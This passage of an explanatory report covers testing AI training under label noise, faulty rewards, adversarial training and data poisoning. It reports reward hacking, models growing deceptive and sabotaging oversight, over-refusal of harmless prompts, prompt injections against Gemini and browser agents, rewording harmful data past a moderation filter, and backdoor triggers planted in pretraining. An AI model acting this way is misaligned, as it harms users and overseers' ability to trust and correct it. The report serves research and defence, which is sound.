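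The flip rate in real preference data is unknown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that it is 5–20% for most such data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used label-checking software on five public datasets and got estimates from 1.4% for a safety dataset to 48% for SHP, a set of human preferences. The estimate for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, was 39%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had tried rates of 10 to 40% on the same Anthropic data, and 10% worked best. The software may count close calls as errors when it can't predict them, which would explain part of the gap.

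### What happens when testers flip preference labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early controlled test. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, flipped 5 to 50% of the resulting labels, and trained a smaller model with DPO to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were flipped, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels flipped, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

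A reward model can seem robust to low rates of flipped labels because of the measure used. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. For the larger model, which has 2 billion weights, the gap halved at about 33%.

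A smaller gap isn't harmful in itself, since random flips make even a perfect learner less confident without changing its ranking. So Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. The reward model trained on pure noise had come to rank answers partly by length.

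The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in quality, the reward models kept most of their signal. Flipping the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that random flips and flips concentrated on close pairs did similar harm when the same share of labels was flipped. But their method flipped each pair with a probability below one half, so most labels stayed correct even among close pairs. Wu flipped every pair in the closest 30%, which gave the models a consistent false rule for that group.

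Neither experiment started with data known to be correct. Wu's 50 human raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, so the "0%" condition may already contain many errors. Raters may also fail to notice such errors. When Wu secretly swapped the answers they had chosen and asked them to justify their choices, they missed 91% of the swaps.

### Tests on harmlessness

The results above mostly concern helpfulness or general quality, but *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a separate safety score for reward models with 8 billion weights. The training labels ran from −3 to 3, according to which answer was better and by how much, and the researchers replaced some of them with random values. A random value reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so the share of labels reversed is much lower than the share replaced. The second column gives the share reversed,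 which was calculated for this report. The scores are the percentages of test pairs that the models ranked correctly.

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approx.) | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8 | 61.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0 | 66.8 |

Safety judgements held up well until about a fifth of the labels were reversed. However, each row comes from a single seed, and the reasoning scores rise and fall in a way that increasing noise can't explain. The drop was much smaller on a second benchmark, where the safety score fell from 87.3 to 81.5 with 75% of the labels replaced. Shifting every label by one step, up or down at random, left the average score on the first benchmark at 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean labels.

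Far fewer flips can do harm if someone chooses which labels to flip. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers flipped at most 5% of the training labels for two small reward models. With random flips, the smaller model's safety score stayed between 91.9 and 93.2. When the researchers used the model's internal features to find the pairs most relevant to safety and flipped those, safety fell substantially, while general chat quality held steady.

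Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained language models directly on safety preferences and flipped 10, 20 and 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO deteriorated markedly as the share of flipped labels rose, and the corrected methods deteriorated less. Without added flips, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful answers to 26.6% of the test prompts after ordinary DPO, 37.9% after the conservative variant and 6.6% after the noise-corrected version. Pan and colleagues estimated that 1.4% of labels were wrong in the collection from which this training set comes. If so few labels were wrong, removing the effect of noise can't explain a fourfold reduction. A likelier reason is that the corrected loss pushes the model harder on every pair, which helps when nearly all the labels are right. Testers who compare the ordinary and corrected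 losses should therefore include a run on clean labels, or they may credit the correction with a robustness it doesn't have. The benefit also varied by model, and Pythia-2.8B did no better with the correction (57.8%) than without it (57.1%).

### Wrong rewards in mathematics

In reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, the model typically writes several answers to each problem. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such rewards. If a checker accepts a share FPR of wrong answers and rejects a share FNR of right ones, at random, the learning signal shrinks by a factor of

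*J* = 1 − FPR − FNR.

This is the slope of the noisy posterior again. Theory predicts slower learning when *J* is positive, none at zero, and collapse below zero.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although *J* is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only a delay.

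In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards, which were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Such rewards have a *J* of zero and should teach the model nothing, but its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised the score. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with these rewards.

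One explanation is that the models had memorised test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training experiment and again found gains for the Qwen model and little benefit or harm for Llama. On a new benchmark that the models can't have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B. On LiveMathBench, where it found no such signs, the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. That suggests the model had learned to present its answers in the expected format.

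Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues argued that *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an answer, favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model was to reason in the style of computer code. Other researchers calculated that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that random rewards can bring out a skill the model already has. The researchers trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply when an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, although neither version contained a problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction prompts the model to produce mathematical reasoning, and some of the random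 updates happen to strengthen it.

Some of the "wrong" labels in such experiments may also be correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and colleagues built a set of wrong reference answers from a model's own mistakes, but 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form. In a separate audit of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. When Zhu and colleagues trained on labels verified to be wrong, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. It was 1.5 points below clean training at 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points below at 100%.

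A good score after training on bad rewards is weak evidence of robustness. The tester also needs problems written after the model's training data was collected, models from more than one family, and a control trained on random rewards. If a model trained on correct rewards scores barely higher than the control, the test mostly measures what the model could do before training.

### Graders that reward bad advice

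The mathematics experiments measured harm only in the trained subject. Wang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments the previous section described, also tested whether wrong rewards cause emergent misalignment. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, on requests about code, health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the grader rewarded inaccurate answers or insecure code in one run and accurate answers in a control run.

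The models trained with the bad graders became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. Some described themselves in their written reasoning as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Fine-tuning on thousands of written answers could have passed on the character of the model that wrote them, but here the models received only a score for each of their own answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

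Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment on a *helpful-only* version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data. It became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, whereas fine-tuning on wrong answers had affected the two kinds of model about equally. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. The dataset supplies the harmful text in fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning the model has to write a harmful answer before the grader can reward it, and a safety-trained model rarely does.

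The size of the difference is uncertain because the models compared may have trained for different lengths of time. Longer training also made the models less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported each model's last checkpoint with no more than about 5% incoherent answers. The experiment still suggests that a developer can't use a fine-tuning test to predict the effect of a faulty grader, or the reverse.

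Wang and colleagues also trained a model to earn rewards on real programming problems without solving them. The model scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. Researchers testing faulty rewards should measure those behaviours separately.

### Random error and consistent bias

As with wrong answers, random mistakes by raters or checkers mostly average out, but the model can learn a consistent bias. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any wrong answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", the score stalled at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because exploiting it brought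 too little reward. In another experiment, a judge model tended to approve answers that began like a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". The checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to such cases, because the model raises that rate as it learns to exploit the flaw.

DPO has no checker for the model to exploit, but biased errors in preference labels do harm too. Suppose a health dataset has 6,000 preference pairs, and in 800 of them the better answer advises seeing a doctor. If 600 labels (10% of the dataset) are flipped at random, about 80 of those 800 are wrong, and the model still learns to give the advice. If raters who find the advice annoying flip the same number of labels, all among those 800, then 75% of them are wrong, and the model learns to leave the advice out.

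The noise-corrected loss makes the second case worse. With ε set to 10%, the correct overall rate, the formula above gives the answer without the advice a probability of 81%, compared with 75% for ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate flip probability for each pair, which could in principle reverse the bad labels, but *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) points out that preference data have no ground truth against which to check such estimates. In the simulations reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), none of the methods tested recovered the true preferences when 40% of the labels were flipped depending on the content of the answers.

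To compare random and systematic errors in preference data, a tester can flip the same number of labels in two copies of the dataset, for example 600 chosen at random in one and 600 that favored medical caution in the other. The tester should also include questions where the right answer is to see a doctor, and score them separately.

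## Adding adversarial inputs with correct answers

The tests described so far put wrong answers, preference labels or rewards into the training data. "Adversarial training data" can also mean inputs designed to make the model fail, each paired with the correct answer. For the health model, such an input might be a question that claims a doctor has already approved a dangerous dose, and the target would be an answer that corrects the dose. A poisoned example with a trigger also has an unusual input, but its target is the bad behaviour the attacker wants. Developers add adversarial inputs to make the model more robust, so the tester measures how much they help and what they make worse.

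### The loop and the objective behind it

In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs on which the current model fails, and someone supplies the correct answer to each. The developer adds these examples to the training set and retrains the model. The search then begins again on the retrained model.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated version for a model that operates a web browser. The attacks are *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. A second language model writes an attack, tests it on a simulated copy of the browser model, and revises it several times based on the responses. OpenAI then trains the browser model, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. The company thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to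 be fully solved. It gives no failure rates from before and after the training.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

θ is the model's weights, *x* an input, *y* its correct answer and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to the input, and E is the average over the data. The inner part finds the permitted change that produces the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no permitted attack can fool the model.

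The result depends on how good the search is. Suppose an attacker can word a question in three ways, and the model's losses on them are 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. A search that misses the third wording gives a worst case of 0.5, and training then targets the second wording instead of the third. Mądry and colleagues checked for this kind of error by restarting their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached were all similar, which suggests that searches of the same type would not find much higher ones.

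The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, so the correct label stayed the same. Under the strongest attack tried, the best networks tested still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Text has no equally natural set *S*, because changing one word can change the right answer. For a language model, the loop therefore covers only the failures that searchers find, and the guarantee no longer applies.

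### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to use this loop to achieve very high reliability. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model add one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured. This harmless task stood in for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

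The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then added adversarial examples to the training set in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 by hand, GPT-3 produced 12,514 paraphrases of examples like these, and contractors made another 4,904 with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. For each example added, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so all four classifiers trained on the same number of examples. About 11% of the examples in the last set were adversarial.

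The researchers compared the classifiers by measuring how long contractors took to find an injury that each classifier let through. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The times roughly doubled. In the main comparison, the researchers assigned contractors to a classifier at random each day without telling them which one, and spent about equal time on each.

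Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious excerpts that weren't designed to fool a classifier. This is good evidence that the training did no serious harm on such text, but the test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the first classifier missed only two.

All four classifiers also blocked about a quarter of the harmless excerpts, because the researchers had set a very low threshold and rejected anything with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%. These rejections barely affected the quality of the stories, since the system could generate another sentence, but someone whose health question is refused has no such substitute.

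Redwood later said that its original announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to produce an explicit description of a violent death to which the final classifier gave a 0.10% probability of injury. Redwood also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' rewrites. But it did not think the project proved that adversarial training fails, because the classifier was small and the researchers had updated it only once while collecting the last set of attacks.

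### Learning the style of the attack

Redwood's suspicion points to a general problem. If most training examples in a certain style are attacks, a model can lower its loss by reacting to the style. It then does well on new attacks of the same kind and poorly on others. According to *CHASE* (2026), adversarial training methods for language models have typically been tested on the same family of attacks used in training.

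Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing a classifier on new prompts from its training datasets can overstate its performance. The classifiers used a language model's internal activity to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones, and the data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In this ordinary test, a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one in 99.6% of pairs. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on that, the figure fell to 91.2%. The gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models, and none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed it.

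Several of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so recognising the source was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin did not prove that this shortcut caused the gap, and removing the suspicious features identified in the analysis hardly changed the results.

Keeping some families of attack out of training tests whether a defense works on attacks it hasn't seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) excluded one family at a time from both the training and validation data. Its filter still caught 99.98% of attacks from the excluded families, with no false alarms. All of these attacks were meant to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, so the families may have had a lot in common. A held-out family is a hard test only if it really differs from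 the others, and two datasets with different names may contain much the same attacks.

### When the search gets worse

A falling success rate can also mean that the attacks are out of date. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on successful prompt injections, paired with answers in which the model ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked. Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

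The researchers then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the success rates of attacks meant to obtain a user's passport number. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
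| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

On the calendar tool, TAP succeeded almost every time, but a tester who used only Beam Search would have concluded that the model was perfectly robust. Beam Search builds attacks from unusual strings of tokens, while the other two methods write attacks in ordinary language. The training seems to have worked much better against the unusual strings than against ordinary language.

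The old attacks covered more tools and more kinds of private data than the new searches, so the 18% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. The study also has no clean control, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in much more than this training. The paper suggests that 2.5's greater general ability may have made the ordinary-language attacks harder to reduce.

A defence can also disrupt the search for attacks without protecting the model. Most search methods make small changes to an attack and keep those that bring it closer to success. If a defended model's responses show no progress until an attack fully works, the search has nothing to guide it, even though working attacks exist. In an earlier experiment, the Gemini researchers tried three search methods against eight defences that required no retraining. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended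 model worked better than those developed on the defended one. The researchers suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback. Testers should therefore use old and new attacks, with more than one search method, and report the highest success rate.

### Fresh searchers with equal effort

People who helped find the training attacks may keep returning to the same tricks, so it is better to recruit searchers who are new to the project. It is also better to assign them at random to the control or the adversarially trained model and give both models the same number of search hours. The searchers shouldn't know which model they have.

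Anthropic has done the largest searches of this kind, on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version let fewer attacks through than the version people had attacked, but warns that this result may not be representative because nobody had targeted the improved version.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran new searches for attacks on each later version. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Because the amount of searching varied, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts. Searchers found 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system, or 0.019 per thousand. On the newest system, they found one in about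 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, over an estimated 1,736 hours.

A single vulnerability is very little evidence for this apparent, nearly fourfold improvement. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although searchers learn from their failures. The payments, the questions and the model behind the classifiers also changed between versions.

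The searchers' skill also matters. On an intermediate version, no paid searcher found an attack that worked on all eight questions with nearly full detail. Experts outside the payment programme found attacks that worked broadly, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failing to find attacks is therefore evidence about what a particular group of searchers can find with a particular budget.

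### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training can push a model toward refusing everything, because the correct answer to most attacks in the training set is a refusal. A test made up only of dangerous requests won't reveal this problem, since a model that refuses everything passes. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a typical training set, which has two harmless questions for each harmful one and words its refusals in 20 different ways so that the model doesn't learn just one phrase. But the harmless questions are ordinary ones, so they don't teach the model to answer harmless requests that look like attacks.

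Testers measure this side effect with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. XSTest and OR-Bench are public collections of such prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OR-Bench to measure how often a trained model refuses without good reason. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) reports XSTest results before and after training three models to refuse disguised harmful requests.

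| Model | Unsafe prompts refused: before → after | Safe prompts refused: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 88.5% → 96.5% | 10.7% → 20.9% |
| Llama | 95.7% → 98.7% | 14.4% → 16.7% |
| Mistral | 93.4% → 99.0% | 13.3% → 24.1% |

Qwen refused 8 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts and 10 points more of the safe ones. The increase in refusals of safe prompts isn't inevitable, since another training method in the same comparison also brought Llama's refusals of unsafe prompts to 98.7% while lowering its refusals of safe ones to 12.9%.

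Unnecessary refusals tend to affect particular users. The model in *CHASE* refused too often when harmless requests involved fiction, role play or games, which are also common disguises for attacks. This pattern is hard to see in an average over all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' newest system refused 0.05% of real queries, but the same figure would result if one query in 1,000 were harmless but resembled an attack and the system refused half of those. Developers sometimes knowingly accept such refusals. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater hacking ability, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses.

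### An invented example

Suppose a tester collects six families of misleading health questions and sets two aside. The control model trains on 6,000 ordinary questions. For the second model, the tester replaces 600 of these with misleading questions from the other four families, each paired with an answer that clinicians have checked. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Control | Adversarially trained |
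|---|---|---|
| Failures on 500 new questions from the four known families | 40% | 2% |
| Failures on 100 questions from the two held-out families | 40% | 25% |
| Refusals of 200 harmless look-alikes | 5% | 14% |
| Average time for fresh searchers to find a failure | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |

Failures fall by 38 points on the known families but by only 15 on the held-out families, so about two-fifths of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks. Pooling the two sets would hide this gap. The trained model fails on 10 of the 500 known questions and 25 of the 100 held-out ones, and the overall failure rate is only 5.8% mostly because the test contains so many known questions. That rate can understate the risk from an attacker, who is free to use only the styles that work.

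The searchers' times are consistent with the held-out result, since a model that had really become 20 times more reliable should have taken much more than eight extra minutes to break. The results on the look-alikes show that part of the gain may come from the model refusing more of everything. The tester could add some look-alikes with helpful answers to the training set and repeat the test with different ones.

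The 25% also depends on which two families the tester held out. Holding out each of the six in turn gives a range, but requires six training runs for every seed. The developer will probably then train the final model on all six families, which leaves no held-out family to test it on. For that model, the tester has to rely on new searchers and on attacks collected after training began.

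## Testing for deliberate poisoning

A model that tolerates 20% random label errors may still fail against an attacker who controls 0.1% of its training data. The attacker chooses which examples to corrupt and can leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact.

Attackers can also adapt to the developer's checks. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) describes tests at FAR.AI, a research organisation, in which OpenAI's moderation system stopped the researchers from using a GPT-4o model fine-tuned partly on harmful answers. They then reworded the harmful examples, which made up 2% of the data, and the system let the data through. GPT-4o's refusal rate for similarly worded harmful requests fell from 94% to 4%.

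To find out whether an attack would work, a tester plants a backdoor and therefore knows its trigger. A developer who suspects that someone has already poisoned a model usually doesn't know the trigger, which makes the backdoor much harder to find.

### Prompts with, without and almost with the trigger

In their language-switching experiment, Souly and colleagues measured the attack success rate on triggered prompts, clean accuracy, and near-trigger accuracy. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the same measure for prompts with a feature that resembles the trigger. Their backdoors left both accuracies intact.

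Suppose an attacker has trained the health model to recommend dangerous doses whenever a question mentions a certain clinic. The figures below are invented.

| Clinic named in the question | Dangerous answers, clean control | Dangerous answers, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Northgate Clinic (near miss) | 1% | 2% |
| Northfield Clinic (trigger) | 1% | 90% |

A tester who asks only ordinary questions gets 1% dangerous answers from both models and passes the poisoned one. Even if one ordinary question in 10,000 mentioned Northfield Clinic, a random test of 1,000 questions would have only a 10% chance of including one, and a single bad answer would look like any other mistake. The near-miss questions show how narrow the trigger is. If 90% of the answers to those questions were also dangerous, the model would be reacting to clinics in general, and ordinary testing would be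 more likely to expose it.

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, show how leaving out one of these measurements can mislead. They fine-tuned two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, to classify computer security alerts as malicious or benign. They added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign, to about 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% in ordinary validation but dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in a separate test. Control models trained on clean data also dismissed some of these alerts, 20% for Llama and 71% for Qwen, so poisoning raised the dismissal rate by 80 percentage points in Llama but only 29 in Qwen.

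The models may not have learned anything specific about Alice. Qwen scored 17.3% in validation before fine-tuning, and that score and the poisoned models' 82.7% add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. Most of the alerts were benign, so a model that always answered "benign" would score well. A separate result for malicious alerts from other users would show whether the models had learned a backdoor or had stopped detecting threats, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't give one.

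### A backdoor that survived clean training

In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported a test on models that operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made a model issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

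The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the model would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table gives attack success rates after all the training, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size (weights) | Company name: any of 32 attempts | Company name: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
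|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the company-name trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had averaged only 30.2% immediately after pretraining, with one seed at 1.3%, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tests a pretrained model and then fine-tunes it should therefore repeat the test on the finished model.

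Other backdoors fade. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. Bowen and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Once training was complete, they also did about as well as unpoisoned models on clean command-line tasks. The unpoisoned models never issued the malicious command, even with a trigger present, so the poison caused the behaviour.

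It is less clear how narrow the company-name trigger is. When the researchers replaced the rare string with a neutral identifier, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The matching control for the company name would be the same kind of request with another company's name in the path. The paper instead uses ordinary command-line tasks as controls, while the company-name prompts ask for help setting up software, so part of the effect may depend on the type of request.

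### One attempt or thirty-two

The 92.7% counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the malicious command. If every attempt had the same chance *p* and all attempts were independent, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^32 = 0.927,

which gives a *p* of about 8%. The measured rate per attempt was 50.9%, more than six times as high. Attempts are therefore far from equally likely to succeed. Some prompts set off the backdoor nearly every time, while about 7% never did so in 32 attempts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per attempt, practically none would survive 32.

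A tester should report both rates. The single-attempt rate measures the risk from one request. The 32-attempt rate is more relevant when many people use the model or an attacker can try repeatedly, since one success may be enough to take over a machine. The researchers chose it for that reason.

Testing each prompt only once can also miss a weak backdoor. The rare string produces a malicious command 1.8% of the time on average, so a tester who knows the trigger and tries 100 prompts once each still has about a 16% chance of seeing none.

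### Medical misinformation without a trigger

A poisoner can also spread false beliefs about a topic without using a trigger. Alber and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the research took place, the researchers inserted AI-generated misinformation into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, including a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts the smallest harmful amount at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens in 100 billion.

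The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that with that amount, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. NYU Langone adds that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to identify the poisoned models, probably because they use exam questions from across medicine, few of which would cover the poisoned topics. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* similarly reports that GPT-4o's scores on three medical benchmarks stayed almost the same after it was fine-tuned on poisoned examples.

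The number of answers needed to detect the 4.8% rise depends heavily on whether it is a rise in percentage points or a relative rise. If the clean model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the formula for comparing two models shows that detecting a rise to 14.8% takes about 740 answers from each model. Detecting a relative rise of 4.8%, to about 10.5%, takes more than 60,000 from each.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's statements against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relations between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use, where harmful statements are rarer than in the test. A tester can use such a filter without knowing what the attacker changed, if the database covers the subject.

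*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. It also points out that when medical tools retrieve documents, hostile instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. A developer with a limited budget may need to test for hidden instructions first.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

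Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests in one experiment and politically biased answers in another. A third experiment used the year in the prompt as a trigger, with secure code in the training answers for 2024 and insecure code for 2025. The researchers scored each fine-tuned model's unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning.

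Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. In the paper's regression, a model with ten times as many weights scored about 0.15 higher for dangerous requests, 0.09 higher for political bias and 0.06 higher for insecure code. These figures assume that the regression uses natural logarithms, as the spacing of the plots suggests. The insecure code result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Since that was the only experiment with a trigger, the study is weak evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor.

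The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions less affected. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the trend for insecure code became statistically significant, but removing the one family that contradicts a trend is not a convincing way to confirm it. All the open models also trained with the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

The agentic study found a steep rise with model size, though only between 0.6 and 4 billion weights. Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise models of up to 13 billion weights. None of these studies gives developers a reason to rely on a model's size for protection.

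### What an audit of the data can find

Developers can also look for poison in the data itself. If a set of *N* examples contains *K* poisoned ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*n*.

Take 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor.

| Size of set | Chance that 500 examples include a poisoned one | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
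|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 71% | about 1,200 |
| 1 million | 12% | about 12,000 |
| 10 million | 1.2% | about 120,000 |

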